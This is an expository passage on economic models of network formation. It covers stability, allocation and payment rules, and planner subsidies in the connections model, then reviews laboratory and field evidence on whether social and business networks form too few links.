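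Giving up anonymity helps only in part. Jackson reports that the economists Dutta and Mutuswami constructed a component-balanced rule that makes some efficient network stable whenever every network with links has a positive value. Their rule is anonymous in that network but not in every other network. Jackson and Wolinsky show that no component-balanced rule can keep every efficient network stable if two players can also pay each other to add a link.

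The theorem does not imply that the connections model is one of the difficult cases. Jackson and Wolinsky show that under an equal split within each component, which meets both conditions, an efficient network is stable if cutting a link never splits a component into two parts, one of which has a higher average payoff than the whole.

The five-player star passes the test because, with c = 0.6, its average payoff is 0.44, compared with 0.225 in a star of four and zero for a leaf on its own. The line in the proof fails because its average is 0.367 when ε = 0.1, while a pair's is 0.5. Jackson gives another example that fails, with seven players. A ring of three is worth 6, a ring of four is worth 20, and the two joined by a single link are worth 28. Joining them adds 2 to the total but reduces the average in the ring of four from 5 to 4, so the player in that ring who has the link cuts it.

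Sharing also helps larger groups to cooperate. In *Strongly stable networks*, Jackson and van den Nouweland show that under equal sharing within components, if any networks exist that no group of players would want to change, they are exactly the efficient ones. The symmetric connections model always has such networks under this rule, because it meets the top-convexity condition that Vannetelbosch and colleagues use for farsighted players. With five players and c = 0.6, no network survives group moves if players keep their own payoffs, but the star does if they share. All five would then move together from the empty network to the star.

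### Equal shares for everyone

A rule that divides the total equally among all players, including those with no links, avoids the impossibility theorem. Each player gets v(g)/n and so gains from a change only if the total rises, which is impossible when the network is already efficient. In the proof's example with ε = 0.1, each player gets 0.367 in the line. Cutting or adding a link would reduce this to 0.333.

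The theorem does not apply to this rule because the rule violates component balance, but that violation has drawbacks. If only two of the three players are linked, the third gets a third of a value they did nothing to produce. Two players in the line would also gain by breaking away as a pair and keeping 0.5 each, so the rule depends on some authority that can prevent people from leaving. In the connections model, nobody would gain by breaking away from an efficient star, but people in other networks can lose most of what they produce. When seven people in a group of 100 form a ring at c = 0.6, each produces a payoff of 0.55 and would keep only 0.0385.

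Jackson and Wolinsky also show that this rule has few alternatives when a network's value depends only on its shape. If an anonymous rule distributes exactly the total value, does not depend on what the network would be worth with one more link, and makes every efficient network stable, then it must divide the value of those networks equally among everyone.

Even with equal shares, a group that starts with no links will not form any. At c = 0.6, the first link would lower the payoff of each of the five players by 0.04, including the three who are not part of it.

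### Payments by outsiders and payments with conditions

An allocation rule does not specify who pays whom. Bloch and Jackson model the payments directly. All players simultaneously name an amount for each possible link. A positive amount is an offer and a negative one is a demand, and the link forms if the offers cover the demands. Bloch and Jackson look for Nash equilibria and for what they call pairwise equilibria, in which no unlinked pair could gain by revising the amounts they named for a link between them.

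In the basic game, only the players at the two ends of a link can pay for it. Bloch and Jackson prove that this is enough to support an efficient network, even as a pairwise equilibrium, whenever benefits never rise with distance and all links cost the same. In their equilibrium for the star, each leaf pays the centre its entire gain from the link, which is 0.65 in the five-player case. These payments are enough because all of a leaf's benefits from other players come through its link with the centre, so the leaf considers them all when it decides what to offer.

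Payments between the two players in a link do not always close the gap. In one of Bloch and Jackson's examples, players A, B and C get 2, 0 and −1 in the line A–B–C, and every other network is worth nothing. The line is efficient, but C needs a payment of at least 1 to accept the link with B, and B gains nothing from that link. A would pay C but is not part of the link. The problem disappears if players can subsidise links between others.

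The same remedy works for the bridge between two islands of ten players, which leaves the two players it links 0.25 worse off each and the other 18 better off by 1.375 each. The 18 could cover the combined loss of 0.5 by paying about 0.028 each, and even one of them paying all of it would still gain 0.875. If all 18 contribute just enough to cover the loss, nobody gains by withdrawing their share, because the bridge would then disappear.

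Outside payments also create a difficulty because a player can withdraw support from several links at once. Bloch and Jackson prove that an efficient network is an equilibrium of this game if every player loses at least as much when several links are removed together as the sum of what they would lose from removing each link alone. In the connections model, this condition holds for a player's own links but not for links in general. A leaf in the star of five at c = 0.6 loses 0.65 if its own link disappears and 0.25 if another leaf's does. If both disappear, it loses only 0.65, which is less than the sum of 0.90. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that outsiders' payments will work in every version of the model, for example when costs vary with distance.

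Payments can fail to produce the efficient network even if links don't affect outsiders. Bloch and Jackson describe three players for whom the triangle is efficient, with a total of 1. A gets 1 from having two links but 2 from having one. B and C each get 0 from two links and −2 from one. A therefore wants to drop a link, and B and C will not make a net payment to A to keep it, because they get 0 from the triangle and could also get 0 by having no links. They can solve this by making every link conditional on the triangle forming, which leaves A to choose between 1 and nothing.

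Payments that depend on which network forms can also pass along a chain. In the line A–B–C, A can pay B to pay C on condition that the entire line forms, so B cannot keep the money and refuse the link to C. Bloch and Jackson prove that payments of this kind can support any network in which no component has a negative total payoff, even if people can pay only those they are linked to.

When links harm outsiders, people may need to pay others not to form them. In Bloch and Jackson's four-player example, if only one pair is linked, its members get 3 each and the other two get nothing. If the other two also link, everybody gets 1. The second pair would gain 1 each by linking and the first pair would lose 2 each, so the first pair could profitably pay the second not to link. Similarly, in the co-author model, B and D could pay A and C not to start a project that would raise A's and C's payoffs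 by 0.25 each and reduce B's and D's payoffs by 1 each. Bloch and Jackson prove that conditional payments for and against links can together support any efficient network as a pairwise equilibrium. Payments against links are unnecessary in the connections model because a new link never harms an outsider.

These results all concern whether an efficient network can be an equilibrium, and Bloch and Jackson leave open when it is the only plausible one. In the five-player case with c = 0.6, the empty network is still a pairwise equilibrium even if players can make conditional payments, because if everyone else makes impossible demands, two players can form only a single link, which would leave them worse off. The group as a whole could agree to the star as a package, since a leaf could offer to pay the centre once all four links are in place.

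### What a planner would have to subsidise

A planner could also get the star started by subsidising links. Suppose the players do not pay each other and the planner names one of the five as the centre. At c = 0.6, the centre needs a subsidy of at least 0.1 on every link. The first leaf also loses 0.1 until a second leaf joins, so the planner has to subsidise both ends of the first link. Once the star has two leaves, each leaf gains 0.15 or more and needs no subsidy.

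| Links in the star | Subsidy needed | Group's total before the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

A planner who subsidised only one link would spend 0.2 and leave the group 0.2 worse off. The subsidy therefore has to cover at least two links to make the group better off, and all four to get the full benefit. Without the last 0.1, the centre would refuse the fourth leaf and the group would lose 1.3. The subsidy also has to continue, because the centre would start cutting links if it ended. The leaves could finance it with a tax of 0.1 each, which would leave every leaf with 0.55.

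Who receives the money makes a large difference. Suppose the planner instead offers slightly more than 0.1 to both ends of any link, so each end's cost falls to just below 0.5. The star then costs the planner about 0.8, half of which goes to leaves who would have kept their links anyway. The ring and the star with a tail are stable too, with totals of 1.5 and 1.7 before the subsidy. If the players met in random order, as in Watts's model, the star would form only once in 21 attempts. Subsidising only the links of a named centre avoids this, because no two other players would want to link to each other.

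If the players can pay each other, the planner needs to do much less. At c = 0.6, a temporary subsidy of slightly more than 0.2 for the first link is enough. Once a third player joins, each leaf gains 0.15 and can cover the centre's loss of 0.1 on their link, so the star can grow without the subsidy. At c = 0.8, the planner has to support every link until the fourth is in place, because a leaf and the centre together lose 0.6 on their link when the star has one link, 0.35 when it has two and 0.1 when it has three.

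A permanent subsidy to the centre is worthwhile if the leaves gain more than the centre needs. At c = 0.8, the centre needs 1.2 in total and the leaves gain 1.8. At c = 0.9, the centre needs 1.6 and the leaves gain only 1.4, so the group is better off with no links.

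## What experiments and field studies show

Jackson and Wolinsky's theorems show that people could leave valuable links unmade, but they don't establish that this happens in practice. Jackson and colleagues describe information networks as "systematically under-connected from a societal welfare perspective", but they cite the connections model itself as support. Direct evidence would be a case where two people decline a link whose total benefit exceeds its total cost, because too much of that benefit would go to others. A missing link alone is not enough evidence, since the link may not be worth its cost or the two people may never have met.

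Researchers rarely know what a link costs or who benefits from it in the field. They set both in a laboratory, so they can calculate what each missing link would have been worth and to whom. But the participants are usually students who play for small sums over an hour or two.

### Groups of four

*It's all about Connections* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2003) reports an early experiment that used the rules of Bala and Goyal, under which one player can form a link alone and pays its whole cost. The participants, 160 students in Zurich, played in groups of four. In each period, everyone chose their links at the same time. Players received 10 points for each person they could reach, including themselves, regardless of how many links away that person was. Each student played five periods in each of three successive groups, which produced 600 networks.

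In the treatment closest to the connections model, a link cost 15 and benefits flowed both ways along it. A first link between two people brings each of them 10, or 20 in total, but whoever pays for it loses 5. The group has 40 points if nobody forms a link and 115 if three links connect everybody. Every group in this treatment ended every period with at least one link. Falk and Kosfeld's figures for how many links each person formed give the following averages.

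| Who benefits from a link, and its cost | Average links per group | Links in the best network | Share of networks that were efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer's side only, 5 | 4.8 | 4 | 41% |
| Payer's side only, 15 | 4.1 | 4 | 52% |
| Payer's side only, 25 | 3.0 | 4 | 49% |
| Both sides, 5 | 3.6 | 3 | 31% |
| Both sides, 15 | 3.0 | 3 | 33% |

When a link cost 15 and benefits flowed both ways, groups built almost exactly the right number of links on average, but two thirds of the networks were inefficient because groups had trouble deciding who should link to whom and who should pay. Groups built too few links only when a link cost 25 and benefited the payer's side alone. In that treatment, a tenth of the networks were empty, although a ring would have given everyone 15 points instead of 10.

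Falk and Kosfeld attribute much of the difficulty of reaching and keeping an equilibrium to a dislike of unequal payoffs. In an efficient equilibrium with two-way benefits and a cost of 15 per link, one person pays nothing and gets 40, while the other three each pay for a link and get 25. Groups reached an equilibrium nine times before the final period, but they were in equilibrium again in the next period only once. When benefits went only to the payer's side, where the ring gives everyone the same payoff, groups stayed in equilibrium at least 82 percent of the time. With two-way benefits and a cost of 5, no group ever formed the theory's strict equilibrium, a star whose centre pays for every link and gets 25 while the leaves get 40.

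Across all treatments, people were more likely to change their links after a period with unequal payoffs, even after controlling for whether their last choice had been the most profitable one. The effect was about three times as strong when benefits flowed both ways. This does not prove that they disliked inequality itself, because someone who stops paying for a link may hope that another player will pay next time.

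Falk and Kosfeld also describe a society that deals with the inequality by taking turns. Among the Maring people of New Guinea, one clan hosts a costly feast for its neighbours, where the clans trade, exchange news and arrange marriages. The guests must host their own feasts in later years, so each clan is at the centre of the star for a time.

### When one player stands out

Goeree, Riedl and Ule tested whether it helps if one player is an obvious choice for the centre. They published the study in a journal in 2009, and their 2005 working paper, *In search of stars*, gives the full design. The 234 participants, in Amsterdam and at the California Institute of Technology, played in fixed groups of six for 30 rounds. Whoever formed a link again paid its whole cost.

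Benefits decayed with distance in this experiment. A direct contact was worth 16 points, a contact two steps away 12 and one three steps away 9. A link cost 24 points. A link between two people with no other contacts would bring them 32 points in total before the cost, but the one who paid for it would lose 8. The best network was a star, which was also an equilibrium if the leaves paid for the links. The centre then got 80 points and each leaf 40.

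In some groups, one player was worth twice as much to the others, or could form links for 7 points instead of 24. The other players only sometimes knew which player this was.

| Group | Stars in rounds 1–5 | Stars in rounds 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| All players alike | 0 of 35 | 2 of 35 |
| One low-cost player, known | 3 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| One low-cost player, hidden | 0 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| One high-value player, known | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
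| One high-value player, hidden | 3 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| One of each, known | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| One of each, hidden | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

The empty network never occurred in any treatment, but groups of equal players almost never built a star. As in Zurich, their networks had the wrong shape and were unstable. Even in the last five rounds, about three of the six players in these groups changed their links from one round to the next.

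If the others know who the high-value player is, a first link to that player is worth forming, because it brings 32 points and costs 24. This cannot be the main reason for the stars, though, because they were just as common when the player's identity was hidden. A first link to a randomly chosen stranger then brought only 19.2 points on average, less than it cost, but groups formed links anyway and found the high-value player over time.

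Having the high-value player at the centre also makes the star less unequal, because each leaf gets 56 points while the centre still gets 80. Goeree and colleagues found that ordinary players tended to change their links after earning less than others, but they found no measurable tendency to do this in groups whose only special player was a high-value one.

In groups with one low-cost player and one high-value player, the network with the highest total payoff, 429 points, was a star with the low-cost player at the center, paying for every link. When everyone knew which players these were, 19 of the last 20 networks were stars around the high-value player, which are worth 377 points, or 88 percent as much. The low-cost player would have earned 61 points at the center of the best network, the lowest payoff in the group, compared with 73 as a leaf of the star that formed.

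### Groups of ten and fifty

More recent work suggests that players' failure to build stars in earlier experiments had a lot to do with how the games were run. In *Experimental Evidence on Group Size Effects in Network Formation Games*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024) let participants in Valencia, in groups of 10 or 50, add and cut links at any time during a six-minute game. In the version with two-way benefits, each person was worth 10 points before decay and δ was 0.9, so a direct contact brought 9 points. The player who formed a link paid 20 points in the smaller groups and 100 in the larger ones. Linking to someone with no other contacts therefore brought a heavy loss, while linking to the centre of a large star was profitable.

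| Average over the last 30 seconds, two-way benefits | Group of 10 | Group of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the best total achieved | 88% | 81% |
| Links per person (in a star) | 0.91 (0.90) | 1.11 (0.98) |
| Average distance (in a star) | 2.0 (1.8) | 2.8 (1.96) |

These groups formed networks close to a star and had enough links. A group of 50 had about six more links than it needed, which lowered its total by around 4 percent of the best possible total. Most of the remaining loss came from routes longer than those in a star.

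The unequal payoffs in a star did not deter the players. The centre of a star of 50 gets 451 points and each leaf 308, and the gap between the highest-earning player and the typical one was about as large as in a perfect star. Choi and colleagues can explain most choices without assuming that players care about fairness. In their account, people mostly make whichever change earns them the most at that moment, with some random errors and sometimes a preference for linking to the most connected person. They attribute the better results to continuous timing, which let players respond to one another instead of all choosing at once. But their groups were also larger than those of Goeree and colleagues, and decay was slower.

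The design also removed one of the obstacles that the connections model predicts. Payoffs did not count during the first minute, so the first links, which would have been the most unprofitable, were free. By the end of that minute, people in the groups of 50 had an average of 2.2 links each. The experiment therefore shows that a group can turn a disordered network into something like a star, but not that it would start forming links from an empty network if the first links had a cost.

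When benefits flowed only toward the player who paid for a link, the larger groups did much worse. The best network was a ring, and groups of 10 achieved 91 percent of its value, but groups of 50 achieved only 37 percent. The groups of 50 had more links per person than a ring, 1.21 instead of 1, but on average only about half of the players belonged to the largest set of people who could all reach one another. A researcher who only counted links would have concluded that these groups were over-connected. Many players had linked to the most popular player, who was often not the best source of access to others.

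The rule for dividing gains between traders and intermediaries can also affect a network's shape. In an experiment on trading networks reported in *Brokerage*, Choi, Goyal and Moisan (2019) found that this rule determined whether people built a very unequal hub or an equal ring.

### Links that need consent

When only one player pays for a link, the leaves of a star can cover the whole cost, so the centre never has to accept links at a loss. The centre can face that choice only if both players must agree to a link and pay for it. Carrillo and Gaduh (2012), in *The Strategic Formation of Networks*, studied mutual consent in groups of six. Pairwise stability predicted outcomes fairly well in that game. Groups tended to reach a pairwise stable network if there was one, and tended not to settle if there was none. Where several networks were stable, groups usually found one with high payoffs.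 Players who departed from their immediate interest often did so by accepting an extra link that they could cut later.

Caldara and McBride (2015), in *An Experimental Study of Network Formation with Limited Observation*, had groups of 12 play the connections model for 15 rounds. A link required both people's consent and cost each of them the same amount, either 0.7 or 1.5 points. Each person a player could reach, directly or through others, was worth 1 point regardless of distance.

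At a cost of 1.5, the best networks connect all 12 people with 11 links, for a total of 99 points. But people gain 0.5 points by dropping the link to a contact who has no other links, so every such network should lose its links, and only the empty network is pairwise stable.

Groups that settled on a network instead chose nearly efficient ones, unlike the empty network, whose total payoff is zero. When the cost of a link was high, groups settled more often if they could see the whole network than if they could see only their own links and those of their direct contacts. Groups that did not settle did worse. Caldara and McBride attribute this to players adding or dropping links at a loss in the hope of a better position later.

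Links that cost more than a direct contact is worth did not lead to collapse, but people had little to gain by cutting them. Suppose 11 people are already connected and one of them accepts a twelfth. That person loses 0.5 points, while the newcomer gains 9.5 and the other ten gain 1 each, a total of 19.5 for everyone else. Slight generosity, or the hope of being treated the same way, would be enough to make someone accept. The group also did not need a central member, because the value of a contact did not decay with distance. In a line of 12, nobody has more than two links, and everyone gets between 8 and 9.5 points.

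With decay, the best network would need a player at the centre. At δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, the centre of a star of 12 would lose 1.1 points per round, while each leaf would gain 2.4. Falk and Kosfeld, Goeree and colleagues, and Choi and colleagues all let one player pay for a link alone, while Caldara and McBride left out decay. None of the four experiments tested whether people would accept a loss at the centre while the others gained.

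Caldara and McBride mainly studied how seeing only part of a network affects the links people form. People who saw only their own links and their contacts' links had more redundant links, as expected, because someone inside a large ring can't tell it from a line. But they also maneuvered less for better positions, which kept more of the group connected, and overall they did better than people who saw the whole network.

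Limited sight of the network could also leave links missing for a reason unrelated to externalities. Suppose the 12 people have formed two separate rings of six. If a link costs 1.5, one between the rings would bring each of the two people it connects a net gain of 4.5. But if each believes that the people they cannot see have no contacts, they expect the link to bring them only 1, which is less than its cost, so neither proposes it.

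### Profitable links that nobody makes

The clearest case of too few links comes from a different game, and externalities are not the main reason. *Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games* (Horvath, 2024) reports an online experiment in which groups of five or nine chose both their links and a costly level of effort over 30 periods. People benefited from their direct contacts' effort, and benefited more when their own effort was higher. Whoever formed a link paid for it. The complete network was best in every treatment.

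In the last ten periods, groups had only about 60 to 80 percent of all possible links. Groups of five earned about 65 percent of what they would have earned in the equilibrium with all links, and groups of nine in a comparable treatment earned only about 34 percent. Given the networks they had, people worked harder than self-interest required, but this did not make up for the missing links.

Horvath calculated that the great majority of the missing links would have been profitable for the people who failed to form them. Participants sought out the hardest workers in the group and ignored the others, although links to the others were also profitable. Neither lowering the cost of links nor telling participants exactly what each link would bring them significantly increased the number formed.

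These networks were under-connected in Buechel and Hellmann's sense, but they do not meet the other half of the test, because much of the missing benefit would have gone to the people who declined the links. A subsidy is the natural remedy when people correctly judge that a link would not make them better off, but it may do little if they overlook links that would benefit them even without a subsidy.

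### Managers' meetings in China

The same question arises in the field, where nobody can calculate the value of a missing link. Cai and Szeidl (2018), in *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, studied 2,820 young Chinese firms. They randomly assigned some firms to small groups whose managers met monthly for a year, and the rest to a control group without meetings. The meetings raised firms' revenue by 8.1 percent. Profits, borrowing and the number of business partners also rose, and the effects lasted at least a year after the meetings ended. Firms randomly placed with better peers grew more.

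Because the assignment was random, these gains are hard to explain by saying that better managers already had more contacts. The managers could have arranged such meetings themselves and apparently had not, so the firms probably had too few useful contacts beforehand. But the gains Cai and Szeidl measured went to the firms that attended, so the missing links resemble Horvath's more than the ones the connections model predicts.

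These managers may have stayed apart because they didn't know who was worth meeting, or because they didn't trust one another. They may also have been glad to join a group but needed someone else to organise it, which is closer to the problem of leaving the empty network. Cai and Szeidl also arranged one-time meetings, which led to fewer partnerships than the regular ones. If managers had lacked only an introduction, a single meeting should have led to nearly as many partnerships. The difference suggests that trust mattered, or that managers needed time to learn what another firm could offer.

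In another part of the study, the researchers gave some managers useful business information and tracked whether it reached others in their group. It did, particularly when the managers were not competitors. The connections model assumes this kind of benefit, and the result suggests that a manager's outside contacts are valuable to the rest of the group. Showing an externality in link formation, however, would also require evidence that managers turned down contacts that would have helped their partners. Part of the 8.1 percent may also have come from customers who left firms outside the groups, in which case the economy gained less than the participants did.

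### Microfinance and village networks

A study of microfinance comes closer to showing that some people's links depend on what others do. *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit Markets* (Banerjee, Breza, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2021) uses data on social networks in 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. A lender that made small loans entered 43 of the villages, and networks shrank more there than in the other 32.

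Links between households that were unlikely ever to borrow were at least as likely to disappear as links that involved likely borrowers, even though it was borrowers who no longer needed to ask neighbours for money. The households that were unlikely to borrow also lost the most informal credit and became less able to keep up their spending when their income fell.

The lender had not chosen the villages at random, so the villages it entered might have changed anyway. Banerjee and colleagues therefore used an experiment in Hyderabad, where a lender had randomly chosen which neighbourhoods to enter first. Years later, when all the neighbourhoods had access to loans, people in the early ones had fewer social relationships than people in the later ones, and this was again true of people who were unlikely to borrow.

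In the connections model, one person's decision to drop a link can make other links less valuable, as when the ring of five unravels. Banerjee and colleagues argue that standard models of this kind do not explain why links are lost so widely across a community. They propose that people form and maintain relationships partly through chance meetings. If borrowers spend less time socialising, others have fewer people to meet and so go out less too.

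The study is good evidence of an externality, because people who gained little or nothing from the loans lost contacts when others withdrew. It does not show that the villages had too few links before the lender arrived, or that they were worse off overall afterwards. The borrowers gained something from the loans, and the study did not measure what it had taken to maintain the lost relationships.

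### Working back from an observed network

Most data on networks come from surveys or records rather than experiments, and even deciding which links exist can be difficult. In *Testing Unilateral and Bilateral Link Formation*, Comola and Fafchamps examined answers to a survey question about sharing risk in Tanzania. A model in which both people have to agree to a link fitted the answers better than one in which either can form it alone. The fit was better still when they treated the answers as statements of whom people were willing to link with, rather than as reports of actual links.

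Data that record each person's willingness to link could help in a search for refused links. If A is willing to link with B but B is not, the data show a refusal that a plain list of links would leave out. But they don't show whether B refused because the link was not worth what the pair would have had to put into it, or because most of its benefit would have gone to A and others.

Researchers have to estimate the costs and benefits of links from people's choices. A common approach is to explain each link by the characteristics of the two people or firms it joins, such as their size and the distance between them. Graham (2019) points out in *Network Data* that such models assume the value of a link does not depend on which other links exist. This assumption rules out the externalities in the connections model.

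One problem with models that include indirect benefits is that several networks can be stable at once. Suppose a researcher observes five people and knows that δ = 0.5, but doesn't know the link cost c. If the five have formed a stable ring, c must be between 0.25 and 0.5625. If they have no links, and that is stable, c must be at least 0.5. At c = 0.6, they would do better in a star, which has a total payoff of 2.2, but at c = 1 no network is better than having no links. The researcher therefore can't tell from an empty network alone whether the group has too few links.

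Knowing the cost would not be enough to predict the network either. At c = 0.4, the star, the ring and the star with a tail are all stable. To calculate how likely each one is, a researcher has to assume something about how groups reach one stable network rather than another. If people met at random, as Watts assumed, the star would have only a 1 in 21 chance of forming. If they instead looked for a natural centre, as they did in the experiment by Goeree and colleagues, stars would be much more common, and a researcher who assumed random meetings could misjudge the costs.

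For larger groups, researchers cannot check every network, since even twelve people make up 66 pairs and more than 70 billion billion possible networks. Graham reviews several ways around this, such as limiting how many links each person can have or modelling the order in which people meet. Another is to simulate networks at different costs and benefits to find values that reproduce how often small patterns, such as triangles, occur in the data. In *Essays on Network Formation and Farsighted Behavior*, Dekel (2023) develops a method specifically for measuring network externalities.

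But patterns like this can have more than one cause. Graham finds that two large American firms are much more likely to share a board member if both also share one with a third firm. In the basic connections model, a shared contact makes a direct link less valuable, so there should be few triangles unless link costs are low. The firms may be similar in ways that keep the cost of links between them low, like players on the same island in Jackson and Rogers's model. They may also benefit from shared contacts in a way the basic model leaves out. And some triangles form automatically, because one person who sits on three boards connects all three firms.

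Random changes to the network would provide better evidence. Researchers could introduce randomly chosen people to a new contact and observe whether others became keener to link with them, which would show whether people value indirect contacts when they choose their links. To measure the externality, the researchers would also have to track how the new contact affected the friends of the people they introduced, and find out how much the introduced people would have had to be paid to make the contact on their own.
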